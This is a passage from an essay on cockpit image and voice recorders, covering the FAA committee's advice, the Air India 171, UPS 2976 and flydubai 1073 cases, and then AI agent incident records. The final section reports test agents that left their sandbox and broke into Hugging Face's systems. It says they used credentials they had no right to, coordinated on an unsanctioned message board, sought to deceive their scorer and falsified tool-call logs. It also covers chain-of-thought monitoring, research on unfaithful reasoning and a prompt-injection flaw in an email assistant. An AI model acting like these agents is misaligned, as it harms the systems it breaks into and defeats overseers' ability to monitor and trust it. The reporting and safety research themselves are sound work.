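It also assumed that cameras would have to store 25 hours of images because new CVRs store 25 hours of sound, though the NTSB's 2015 recommendations did not ask for that. By contrast, the working paper in appendix B5 said "There is no reason to record the entire flight" and suggested that cameras run only below 10,000 feet. This limit would save memory and spare crews from being filmed for most of a long flight, but it would have missed the start of the dives on EgyptAir 990 and SilkAir 185, which both began above 30,000 feet.

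The committee recommended a cost-benefit analysis before any requirement, and wanted it to include crews' loss of privacy. It called it "questionable" that the costs and data protection problems outweigh the benefits. Taken literally, this favours cameras, but the rest of the passage makes clear that the committee meant the reverse. It also cited the risk of trauma to investigators who have to watch a fatal crash repeatedly.

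### Three airliners with something to film

Appendix B5 gives supporters of cameras better evidence than the committee's recommendations do. The paper describes three airliner cases, which matter because most earlier evidence came from helicopters.

The most useful case involves an Indonesian MD-83 whose operator had voluntarily installed a cockpit image recorder. One engine exceeded its limits in flight. The FDR showed that the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, had switched off at about the same time, and investigators considered whether the aircraft had malfunctioned. The video showed that the crew had pushed the thrust levers forward just beforehand, which disconnected the autothrottle and led to the problem. The paper does not give the date or name the operator, but it describes images changing the explanation of an event on an airliner that had an FDR, and ALPA had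 long doubted that such cases existed.

Atlas Air 3591, a Boeing 767 cargo flight, crashed into Trinity Bay, Texas, in February 2019 after someone in the cockpit accidentally activated the go-around mode, which commands a climb. The flight data recorder captured the mode change but not the button press, which the NTSB said images would have helped to confirm. An extra data parameter, the committee's preferred solution, could also have recorded the press, but a camera might have shown whose hand or arm touched the button.

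The last case supports both sides of the debate. In September 2018 an Air Niugini Boeing 737 came down short of the runway at Chuuk, in Micronesia, while an engineer in the cockpit's spare seat was filming the approach on his phone. His video helped investigators from Papua New Guinea, who then published images from it. Part of the video is on YouTube with the pilots still identifiable. As with the Robinson R66 crash in Australia, the pictures became public through the investigation rather than a leak.

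The full committee reduced all this to one sentence, acknowledging that cockpit video had proved valuable in some accidents and incidents. Only the appendices describe what the video had shown.

### What the committee took from CAP 762

The committee accurately reported the British study's findings on the risk of misreading images, the need for training and corroboration, and the case against filming pilots' faces. It advised following these findings if the FAA ever requires cameras. That advice is sensible, and following it would remove some of the pilots' objections.

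It had weaker evidence when it repeated the CAA's warning that monitoring people during complex tasks "has been shown" to make them perform worse. The CAA had taken that warning from earlier psychological research with mixed findings and did not test it in its own trial.

The committee also acknowledged that images could provide additional information, but it left out most of what they had revealed, including the blank displays and failed actions. The screen recorder it preferred would probably capture a blank display, but not a pilot pulling at a stuck lever.

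To show how video can mislead, the committee reused the example of a foot on a moving rudder pedal, which John Cox of ALPA gave at the NTSB's 2004 hearing. The example does not rule out using a camera to identify whose hand moved a switch.

### Why helicopters got different advice

Elsewhere in its report, the committee supported cameras. In RTR4, it recommended image and audio recorders on every helicopter in Part 135 operations. In RTR5, it recommended them for new and existing turbine helicopters in those operations, though the explanation limits part of that requirement to new aircraft and to operators with at least 25 helicopters. RTR7 would require manufacturers to install them in all new turbine helicopters. Taken literally, these recommendations contradict HRT5.a, which opposes an image recorder requirement anywhere in Part 135.

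The committee gave a partial explanation. It limited RTR4 to rotorcraft in a footnote, and wrote in its discussion of RTR5 that airlines' existing recorders already supply the necessary data. Many light helicopters have no recorder, which is a good reason to treat them differently from airliners, but not from the small charter aeroplanes that HRT5.a also covers. The King Air that crashed near Strasburg, Colorado, in 2001 had no recorder either. For such aeroplanes, the committee suggested that the FAA consider requiring flight recorders without cameras.

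Privacy explains even less of the difference. Charter helicopters probably fly abroad less often than airliners, so foreign courts and broadcasters are less of a worry. But their pilots are less likely to have a union contract that limits what an employer can do with the images. The two working groups that drafted the advice took very different views of such use:

| Subject | Airliner group | Helicopter group |
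|---|---|---|
| Employers' use of images | A threat to the non-punitive safety culture if they punish crews | A deterrent to rule-breaking and a tool for "training and performance evaluation" |
| Encryption | A possible way to enforce privacy | Operators should be able to read the data without it |
| Surviving a crash | Must resist impact and fire | Must resist impact, and a GoPro might do |
| Pilots' union representatives | 7 of 34 participants | None of 11 |

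The last row probably explains much of the difference. The airliner group included five people from ALPA and two from CAPA. The helicopter group consisted mostly of manufacturers and operators, including Robinson, which already fitted cameras as standard. Nobody in the helicopter group represented the pilots the cameras would film. Its recommendations would let employers use cameras for discipline, as managers had intended before the Talkeetna crash in 2013.

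The helicopter group also accepted less crash-resistant recorders than the NTSB wanted. It calculated that investigators had recovered data from about 85 per cent of devices that did not meet the crash-resistance standard, and thought that cheaper equipment would reach more helicopters. Fire would still destroy some recordings, as it did after the Frisco crash in 2015, but the trade is probably worthwhile because most of the fleet has no recorders.

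### Changes the committee wanted in the law

The committee added recommendations on privacy in section IX.A, although the FAA had not asked for them. It wanted new limits on the use of cockpit recordings in FAA enforcement and stronger protection for information that identifies crew members. It also wanted the NTSB to publish only summaries, not transcripts, of voice and image recordings.

Appendix B10 reproduces a version of section 1114 that goes further than the 2000 law. The NTSB must now publish any still image it considers relevant from a cockpit video, after protecting information that readily identifies anyone, including the dead. US law would therefore allow the board to release a picture like the Australian one of the R66 pilot with his sandwich, provided it hid his identity. Publishing only summaries would protect crews better, but would make it harder for outsiders to check the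 board's interpretation.

The committee also asked the NTSB to erase recorders before returning them, much as ALPA's Jim Johnson had suggested at the 2004 hearing. One reason it gave was that the NTSB had no guidance on returning recorders, but appendix B10 quotes detailed guidance on this from the NTSB's handbook.

The FAA could not make all of these changes even if it agreed with them, because only Congress can amend section 1114 and the NTSB controls its own procedures.

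### The December addendum

The FAA asked the committee to clarify its advice on helicopters. The committee responded on 22 December 2025 with the FAA's *Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee Report Addendum (Tasking 4.l)* (2025), which recommends a low-cost audio and image recorder for turbine helicopters with fewer than ten passenger seats. The addendum recommends making the recordings accessible for safety monitoring as well as accident investigation, and sets no limits on how employers may use them.

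Ten organisations agreed with the addendum as written, and two did not return a ballot. ALPA and CAPA were among the ten, and this time neither added a comment. Both therefore endorsed a camera requirement for small helicopters without the privacy conditions they wanted for airliners.

The FAA does not have to follow the committee's recommendations. In July 2025 it told The Air Current that it would "carefully evaluate" the committee's report. If it accepts all of the recommendations, it will require cameras in helicopters but not in airliners. The group that proposed this included union representation for airline pilots but none for the helicopter pilots.

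## 2025 and 2026: Air India 171, UPS 2976 and flydubai 1073

Indian investigators published their first findings on the crash of Air India 171 seven weeks before the FAA committee completed its advice against cameras in airliners. Both engines had lost their fuel supply, as on EgyptAir 990, and the flight data recorder again showed when the fuel switches moved but not who, if anyone, had moved them.

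### Air India 171 and the fuel switches

On 12 June 2025, Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787-8 bound for London Gatwick, crashed seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people aboard and 19 people on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published a 15-page preliminary report a month later.

Each engine on a 787 has a fuel control switch between the pilots' seats, with positions marked "run" and "cutoff". A locking feature is meant to stop anyone from moving a switch by accident. The sequence below takes the time of the crash from IANS's *Air India Crash* (2026) and details of the preliminary report from AVweb's *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Why did AI 171's fuel switches move to cutoff?* (2026).

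| Approximate seconds after take-off | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The aircraft left the ground at 08:08:39 UTC |
| 3 | It reached 180 knots, its highest recorded speed, and the first fuel switch went to "cutoff" |
| 4 | The second switch went to "cutoff" |
| 13 to 18 | Both switches returned to "run" |
| After that | One engine began to recover, the other relit but did not recover, and a pilot sent a Mayday call |
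| 35 | The aircraft crashed |

On the voice recording, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. The Indian bureau paraphrased this exchange, published no transcript and did not identify the speakers. The first officer was flying and the captain was monitoring, but that does not show who moved the switches.

The pilot who denied moving the switches may have been telling the truth, either because his colleague had moved them or because neither of them had. He may also have moved them without realising it, or lied. Investigators can probably tell the two voices apart, which would narrow the possibilities but would not show whether the denial was true.

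### The dispute over deliberate action

According to The Air Current, the exchange soon left some people in the industry almost certain that a pilot had cut off the fuel deliberately, while others took the denial as clear evidence that he had not. A year later, Hindustan Times wrote that the exchange suggested the cut-off may have been unintentional. In January 2026, according to NDTV, Bloomberg reported that investigators were increasingly focusing on deliberate pilot action as the probable cause. The Indian bureau has published no such finding.

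On 12 July 2025, the Indian Commercial Pilots' Association condemned the "reckless and unfounded insinuation of pilot suicide" and asked for restraint until the investigation ended. Gajara reports in *AI-171 Crash* that the Federation of Indian Pilots sent the bureau a technical brief shortly before the first anniversary of the crash, rejecting what it called leaked suicide theories. The federation proposed that an electrical failure might have caused the engines' control computers to shut down both engines. It wanted Boeing to decode the maintenance messages the aircraft had sent by data link.

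Amit Singh of the Safety Matter Foundation raised a related objection in Business Today's *Air India Ahmedabad crash* (2026). He argued that the ram air turbine, an emergency generator that drops into the airflow when an aircraft loses normal power, deployed so early that something may have gone wrong at or near lift-off. He also wanted investigators to do more than say that the recorder had registered the switches at "cutoff".

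Singh's second point is a good one, because an FDR records a switch's electrical signal, which does not prove that the switch itself moved. But a false signal would not easily explain why one pilot asked the other about cutting off the fuel, unless he was reacting to a display. Hindustan Times also reported that the engines had been working normally until the cut-off, which makes it less likely that they failed first and the crew then used the switches to restart them.

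A faulty lock was another possibility. In 2018 the FAA had warned in an advisory bulletin that the locking feature on some Boeing fuel switches might be disengaged. Air India had not carried out the suggested inspections because they were not mandatory. After the crash it inspected its 787s and 737s and found no problems. In February 2026, the pilot of another Air India flight wrote in the defect log that the left engine's fuel switch had slipped from "run" to "cutoff" and would not lock, Business Today reported.

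On 29 July 2026 the Indian government told Parliament that investigators had found nothing wrong with the locks on the crashed aircraft's fuel switches. They were still examining the thrust control module, which contains the thrust levers and fuel switches, at the manufacturer's facility in Seattle. The minister, Murlidhar Mohol, said the final report was in its last stages. *Indien* (2026), from the German aviation site aero.de, described the government's statement as a partial retreat from the theory that the switches had malfunctioned.

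Working locks make it much less likely that vibration or a brushing sleeve moved both switches within a second. The remaining explanations are the electrical theory, which the inspection of the locks did not address, and a pilot moving the switches by hand. The pilot may have done so by mistake, perhaps while intending to do something else. In the autumn of 2026, NDTV still based its account of the switches on the preliminary report.

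### What a camera could have settled on Air India 171

A camera with a clear view of the switches could have shown whether they moved at all and, if so, whether a hand moved them and from which seat. At four images a second, it would have taken about four pictures between the first movement and the second. It could also have shown who put the switches back to "run", which might indicate who was trying to save the aircraft.

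Even with cockpit video, investigators would still have had to decide what the pilot meant to do. Images of a pilot calmly operating both switches and then doing nothing would suggest intent, while images of a hand moving quickly among several controls might suggest a mistake. Many sequences would not clearly fit either pattern, and investigators cannot ask the pilots because both died. The Air Current predicted only that, without high-quality cockpit video, the investigation would almost certainly be longer, more fraught and less conclusive.

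Cockpit images might help most with public trust. Indian pilots' groups do not accept a theory that reached them through leaks and a two-sentence paraphrase. They may not accept it from the bureau either if it rests on an inference from switch data. Egypt's aviation authority rejected the NTSB's inference about EgyptAir 990 on similar grounds. Images could also have cleared both pilots if the switches had stayed at "run" while the recorder registered "cutoff".

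A camera aimed down at the switches, which lie between the seats, could have recorded the pilots' hands and sleeves without their heads and shoulders. Such a camera would be close to a Class C recorder, which the FAA committee advised against requiring. The committee preferred to record switch positions, but the FDR on Air India 171 had already done that.

### How members of the public rebuilt the UPS 2976 recording

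UPS flight 2976, an MD-11 cargo aircraft bound for Honolulu, crashed on 4 November 2025 after an engine separated from its wing during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky. Its three pilots and 12 people on the ground died. Unlike Air India 171, the crash raised no question about which pilot had moved a control. It became part of the debate over cockpit cameras in May 2026, when members of the public recreated the sound of the pilots' last moments from a document the NTSB had published.

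The NTSB's engineers heard a high-pitched ringing on the voice recording. It began just after the aircraft raised its nose for take-off and continued until the recording ended. To identify it, they recorded sounds in the cockpit of another MD-11 and compared spectrograms of the two recordings, according to Jalopnik's *Crashed UPS Plane's Flight Crew's Final Words Extracted From A PDF*. A spectrogram plots a sound's frequencies against time, using colour or brightness to show how strong each frequency is at each moment.

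The board put the spectrograms in its public docket, the online file of evidence for an investigation, when it held a two-day hearing on the crash. Scott Manley, an engineer who makes videos about space and aviation, noticed them and wrote on Twitter that the NTSB might have accidentally released cockpit audio. Some of his followers decided to find out whether it had.

A spectrogram contains most of what a computer needs to rebuild the sound. Software makes one by cutting a recording into short, overlapping slices and measuring the strength of each frequency in each slice. Someone reversing the process can read those strengths from the colours in the picture. But the picture leaves out the phase, the point each sound wave had reached in its cycle, and without the phase the waves do not add up to the right sound.

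Software can estimate the missing phase. The Griffin-Lim algorithm, published in 1984, does so in repeated steps:

1. It guesses a phase for every frequency in every slice and builds a sound from the result.
2. It makes a new spectrogram of that sound, which produces a new set of phases.
3. It keeps the new phases, puts back the strengths from the original picture, and builds the sound again.
4. It repeats this until the sound's spectrogram closely matches the original.

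This works because neighbouring slices overlap and must match in the sound they share, which rules out most wrong guesses. The result is an approximation, and its quality depends on how much detail the picture preserved.

John McElhone, who runs a small company that makes electrical turbines, told Michigan Public (*The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private*, 2026) that he knew nothing about audio. He used AI coding tools to turn the spectrograms back into sound in about ten minutes. He said the AI had used existing methods and that a person could have written the code by hand, but much more slowly. McElhone did not publish his version, but others published theirs.

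Skores (2026) reports in *A PDF let the internet hear the final words in the cockpit* that the clip that spread online covered the last 30 seconds of the flight and included echoes, background noise and the test sounds from the other aircraft. An NTSB spokesperson said the board had published this kind of analysis for years and that nobody was aware anyone could recreate audio from a picture. Audio engineers had known how to do it for four decades, though people inside the NTSB may not have known.

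### What the NTSB did about it

The NTSB closed its entire online docket system, cutting off public access to documents from thousands of investigations. In *Docket Status*, the notice that replaced the system, the board acknowledged that people had used its pictures to reconstruct "approximations" of cockpit audio, and that other investigations besides UPS 2976 had such pictures. By the end of May, it had reopened most dockets, including the one for UPS 2976, but was still reviewing 41.

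The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, called the posts "disgusting" and "manipulated". She urged social media platforms to take them down, but the law that bars the NTSB from disclosing cockpit recordings does not stop others from posting them. The board could remove the spectrograms from its own website and ask X and Reddit to remove the clips, but it could not recall spectrograms that people had already downloaded from this or earlier dockets.

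NTSB spokesman Peter Knudson told Michigan Public that the board had evaluated "additional safeguards" but did not describe them. The board had resumed publishing new evidence by 18 August, when it added material to the docket on the January 2025 crash of an air ambulance in Philadelphia. The additions included a report on the cockpit voice recorder, according to AVweb's *NTSB Releases New Video, Investigative Details From Fatal Philadelphia Learjet Accident*, which does not mention spectrograms or any change in how the board prepares such reports.

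The simplest safeguard would be to stop publishing spectrograms of cockpit sound. The board might instead be able to publish only the frequencies around an unexplained noise, leaving out most of those that carry speech. Either change would make the board's work harder for outsiders to check. Investigators had still not identified the ringing sound after the hearing, and an outsider who recognised its pattern might have helped.

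### What the reconstruction does to a promise of privacy

Until 2026, supporters of cameras could point to a good American record of protecting cockpit recordings, because the best-known failures since the 1990 law, the Cali broadcast and the Germanwings leak, followed crashes abroad. The UPS audio then became public after an American accident, through the agency that Congress had told to protect it.

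It also became public without a leaker or a court order. The NTSB kept the recording in a secure laboratory but released an analysis it thought was harmless. Stricter control over who could hear the tape would not have helped, and neither would encrypting the recorder, since the engineers had to decode the sound to analyse it. The board's promise depended on a mistaken technical judgement about what people could do with a picture.

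A promise about video would depend on more judgements of this kind. If the NTSB published a still image with the crew's identities hidden, as US law allows, software might later undo a weak blur, or match a pilot's build and movements to other footage. Tables of measurements, like those the Australian investigators took from the R66 video, could also reveal more than intended if they were detailed enough for a stranger to animate the crew's hands.

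This gives unions a better argument than the one about careless officials, because the board could follow its procedures today and still expose a crew ten years later. But the argument mainly concerns what investigators publish, and it does not show that the NTSB would misuse a camera's images. The board could reduce the risk by withholding the pictures and detailed measurements and publishing only written findings, much as the FAA committee had suggested. The public would then have to trust those findings, a serious drawback in a case like Air India 171, where pilots already distrust what they have heard about the evidence.

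The harm to the UPS crew's reputation was probably slight. Manley, a pilot, thought they sounded calmer and "more professional" than their transcript had suggested. But the families had no say in whether strangers could listen to the pilots' last 30 seconds, and convincingly reconstructed pictures would probably distress them more than the sound did.

### The attack on flydubai 1073

On 30 September 2026, the co-pilot of flydubai flight 1073 allegedly attacked his captain, Smit Machchhar, in the cockpit. The Boeing 737 MAX 8 was carrying 174 passengers from Dubai to Tel Aviv. The attorney general of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Hamad Saif Al Shamsi, said the co-pilot had used a crash axe, an emergency tool for breaking through doors and panels, and had tried to take control of the aircraft.

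The aircraft then dived. Khaleej Times' *Flydubai reserves further comment as probe into FZ1073 ‘terrorist act’ continues* (2026) cited Flightradar24 tracking data showing a drop of more than 14,000 feet in under 30 seconds. Lo Nostro (2026), in *Key aircraft incidents that reshaped aviation safety rules since 9/11*, put the drop at 16,000 feet in 30 seconds. The lower figure is equivalent to about 28,000 feet a minute. Passengers and off-duty crew entered the cockpit and helped to stop the dive. The aircraft landed safely at Tabuk in Saudi Arabia, and everyone aboard survived.

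UAE prosecutors called the attack terrorism. The Saudi interior ministry said its preliminary investigation had found that the co-pilot assaulted the captain. *In-flight attack on FlyDubai pilot puts aviation security measures under fresh scrutiny* (Metz, Yamat and Marcelo, 2026) reports that Emirati, Saudi and Israeli authorities are investigating, with help from the United States and Oman. Israeli officials said the co-pilot had planned the attack before he joined the airline, but Khaleej Times reported on 3 October that nobody had officially confirmed any theory about his motive. Al Shamsi said investigators still had to complete technical checks and analyse physical and digital evidence, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cine este copilotul acuzat că a încercat să comită un atac terorist*.

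### What images would add when witnesses survive

Investigators of the flydubai attack can ask people what happened in the cockpit, which was impossible after EgyptAir 990 and Air India 171. The captain has described the struggle publicly, in a video call with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. According to HírTv's *A Flydubai másodpilótája vészhelyzeti fejszével támadt rá a kapitányra* (2026), he said that he used the last of his strength to open the cockpit door from the inside, and that passengers then helped to control the situation. Passengers have also given accounts, and one said the co-pilot had asked to be killed.

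These witnesses can probably establish the main facts without a camera. The attacker's identity does not seem to be in dispute, and the recorders should supply the aircraft's movements and the sounds of the fight. Images would add less here than they would have on Air India 171.

Cameras could still help with the first part of the attack. The passengers outside the cockpit could not see it, so the only witnesses are the captain, who was badly hurt, and the co-pilot, who is accused of a serious crime. Neither is an ideal witness to the order of events. The co-pilot may have pushed the nose down deliberately, or one of the men may have fallen against the controls. A 737's two control columns normally move together, so data on their position would not show who was pushing. A camera might show this if the struggle did not block its view.

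Images could also show who stopped the dive. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, credited passengers and crew members who stormed the cockpit, while flydubai said that off-duty crew had secured the aircraft. Lo Nostro credited the injured captain's heroics for the safe landing. These accounts may all be true of different moments, and time-stamped images would show their order. Airlines could use the images to judge how long a pilot needs to open the door during a struggle, and whether a crash axe should be within reach of both seats.

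The most immediate proposals did not depend on cockpit image recorders. Eyal Hulata, Israel's former national security adviser, told Metz and colleagues that crew members would probably now face heavier screening. A camera would be unlikely to deter someone who expected to die in the attack.

The case also shows what pilots fear about cockpit images. A camera would have recorded a man attacking his colleague with an axe, and the captain would have had to live with the possibility that strangers would watch the footage. Five governments are already involved in the investigations, so a promise of confidentiality from any one of them would not be enough. Prosecutors would almost certainly want the images as evidence. Purpose limitation, as the unions define it, would forbid that use, although the pilot who was attacked might well want the prosecution to have them.

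### The renewed call for cameras

The attack revived the debate over cockpit cameras within days. NDTV reported that images would probably have been invaluable to investigators, and cited Air India 171 and EgyptAir 990 as earlier cases where they would have helped. It reported that pilots' unions remained concerned about privacy and misuse, and gave the UPS reconstruction as a recent example of the risk. It quoted no union on the flydubai attack.

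The UPS reconstruction strengthened the unions' objection about misuse, but it did not support their claim that images lack value. Air India 171 made that claim harder to defend, because the aircraft's data on the fuel switches did not answer the central question.

After the flydubai attack, the FAA said it was still reviewing its committee's advice, more than a year after receiving it. A requirement for cameras on US airlines would not have applied to Air India or flydubai. It would have covered UPS 2976, but surveillance video had already shown the engine separating from the wing.

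## 2025 and 2026: recording the reasoning of AI agents

Like the investigators of Air India 171, people who investigate AI agents may have a record of what happened but not of why. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools such as a browser or a terminal. Its logs can show every command it gave without showing why it gave them.

Most current agents run on language models, and many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called the chain of thought, is a record of deliberation that no cockpit recorder provides. Developers can store it but rarely let outsiders read it, and experiments have shown that it can leave out what produced an answer.

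### What an agent leaves behind

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) set out what investigators would need after an agent causes harm. They borrow from aviation's methods for classifying human error and sort causes into three groups: the system itself, such as its training; its circumstances, such as a malicious web page; and faults in how it handled the task, such as misreading a request. The chain of thought is one of the few records they list that help investigators with all three.

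| Agent record | What it stores | Nearest cockpit equivalent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and results | Each command and what came back | FDR | An agent may be able to alter the log |
| Screenshots | The pages in an agent's browser | Class C image recorder, which films instruments | The screenshot is often the agent's own input, whereas a pilot may not have read a filmed display |
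| Messages | What the agent wrote to users or other agents | CVR | Agents may use channels that nobody logs |
| Chain of thought | Working text written before an answer or action | CVR, loosely | No colleague hears it or replies |
| Internal activations | The numbers a model computes as it processes text | None | Researchers can only partly interpret them |

No agent record matches a Class A camera, which films the crew's conduct, but an agent's tool calls already show what it did. The chain of thought is closer to speech, so the voice recorder is a better comparison, though still a poor one. Pilots speak mainly to be heard by each other, whereas a model writes its chain of thought as part of doing the task. An agent may also leave thousands of pages, far more than the one repeated phrase that the relief first officer on EgyptAir 990 left investigators.

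A model's internal activations are comparable to activity in a pilot's brain, which cockpit recorders do not capture. Researchers search these activations for patterns that correspond to particular concepts, but the method is still experimental. Investigators can also rerun a model under the same conditions, which they cannot do with a pilot. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to keep the exact model version and settings, and to give investigators access to the model after serious incidents.

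One of their examples is a flaw that security researchers found in 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make it reveal confidential information. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public notices described what had happened, but not whether the model had failed to tell the attacker's instructions from the user's or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Those faults may need different fixes, and the chain of thought could help tell them apart.

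### What investigators had after the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness to exploit. OpenAI had disabled some of its usual safeguards for the test and meant to keep the agents off the internet. The agents reached it anyway, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

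Hugging Face had only the intruders' actions to work from. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 20 July, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test. It later invited in three outside researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their 91-page report and OpenAI's 37-page report came out on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

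The outside researchers had far more evidence than Hugging Face did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe two main records. One was a copy of an unsanctioned message board on which about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and unedited chain of thought. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

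To check how complete the transcripts were, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Because most transcripts had small gaps, the researchers could see only a little over 90 per cent of that activity.

The transcripts also lacked a timestamp for each action, which flight recorders routinely provide. OpenAI said it did not have enough time or computing power to reconstruct the timestamps. The researchers estimated them instead and checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times.

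With so many agents involved, the researchers had trouble telling which agent had done what, much as the NTSB had trouble telling which pilot moved a control. Agents signed their messages with names they had made up, and one wrote that it had posted under another's name by mistake. At first the researchers could not be sure that each name belonged to a single agent. Once they had the fuller set of transcripts, they could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it.

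### What the reasoning showed about motive

When investigators write of an agent's motive, they mean the goal stated in its reasoning or suggested by its behaviour, which need not imply human feelings or intentions. Before the August reports, the usual explanation, which Fortune (2026) reported in July, was that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to their test. Fortune also quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously.

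The agents' chains of thought suggested that their main goal was instead to learn about, or gain access to, the scorer, the program that would mark their work. Wijk and colleagues took 100 agents that had joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment and had an AI model label the reasons each had written down. Ninety-seven mentioned this goal, 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. The model also assigned each agent one primary motive, which was the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30 per cent.

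The researchers treated these figures as tentative. They had no time to inspect the labels closely, and they thought the two leading motives were often hard to separate, because an agent might want another's transcript to learn how the scorer worked. In their summary, they wrote only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives a different motive, saying the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues' explanation fits the evidence better. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the code that counted as a correct answer. But they had also read a paper about the test and inferred that the scorer would reject a correct code if the transcript showed they had obtained it improperly, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer.

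OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the agents could have submitted their codes and passed. Investigators with only the tool calls would have seen that the agents had a passing answer and kept searching, but would have had to guess why. The chains of thought recorded the mistaken belief that led the agents to continue. Flight investigators have often lacked this kind of evidence. In the Kegworth investigation, for example, they could not establish what the pilots had been able to read on their vibrating instruments.

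In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, the researchers also found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that their actions were unintended or out of scope. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server, "not HF infra". Another decided on ethical grounds not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, which supports Carreira's impression of caution, but it kept using credentials it had no right to use. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none did.

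Some causes lay outside the chain of thought. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents had in effect been given an impossible task and a lot of time to work on it. As with SpaceShipTwo, investigators used a detailed record of individual conduct to trace causes back to the organisation that had set the conditions.

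### When agents altered the record

A pilot can pull a recorder's circuit breaker, as somebody may have done on SilkAir 185, but cannot easily make an FDR store a false reading. By contrast, Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, in which one of OpenAI's agents had falsified part of the record of its tool calls. In one trial, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST".

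All the falsified entries the researchers found were small and obvious tests. They thought the true number was probably somewhat higher, because their search had missed some cases, and they could not rule out subtler changes. They found no sign that an agent had rewritten earlier entries in the real transcripts, although many agents wanted to.

By contrast, OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries in transcripts that OpenAI itself supplied. The company may have been referring to other logs or other runs, but neither report explains the discrepancy, and the outside researchers had not seen OpenAI's report before publication.

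The agents showed little interest in falsifying their chains of thought, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Air investigators use the FDR to check what pilots say, but here the agents' words helped expose false entries in the record of their actions.

### Who read the transcripts

The three researchers could not read all of the transcripts themselves in six days. There were more than a thousand, and many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for most of the reading. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of computing for free, by the researchers' estimate.

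The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart and invented differences between two sets of records. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers did not catch the model lying but were not confident they would have noticed.

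The investigator who reported smoke in the British simulator trial may have been influenced by what he had already heard. The Hugging Face investigators faced a more serious problem of this kind, because a flaw shared by the agents and their AI reader could distort the whole account. A model from a different developer might have provided a check, but it is unclear from the report whether the researchers could have used one.

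Scale also affects efforts to catch misconduct as it happens. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an early success in which an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating during tests. OpenAI now wants automated monitors to read the chain of thought wherever its models can use tools, and to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding a concern. It says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

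OpenAI made that estimate with hindsight, and an alert helps only if someone acts on it. The company missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to agents in the same test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

### How far to believe a chain of thought

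In the Hugging Face case, nobody could check the agents' stated reasons against their real ones. Researchers can do so in an experiment if they control what influences the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, another AI developer, did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's suggested answer or an answer hidden in the question's formatting code. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned the hint.

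Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a flaw that gave wrong answers a high score. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six task types they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

These results make it unsafe to assume that an agent isn't cheating just because it never mentions cheating. The models tested are now old, though, and the questions were short enough that a model could answer them without writing out how a hint influenced it.

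A model's written reasoning may be more revealing on longer tasks. Tomek Korbak and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that a model doing a difficult task often has to use its chain of thought as working memory, so it cannot easily keep its plans out of the text. They called this a fragile opportunity because new training methods or model designs could remove it.

The 2026 evidence is consistent with their argument. The attack took days of planning, and OpenAI described the models as "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the scorer. But this was one incident, and investigators could count only the motives that agents wrote down. If a quarter of the agents had also acted for some unstated reason, the tally of 97 out of 100 would be the same. Wijk and colleagues also marked several passages of the written reasoning that they did not fully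 understand.

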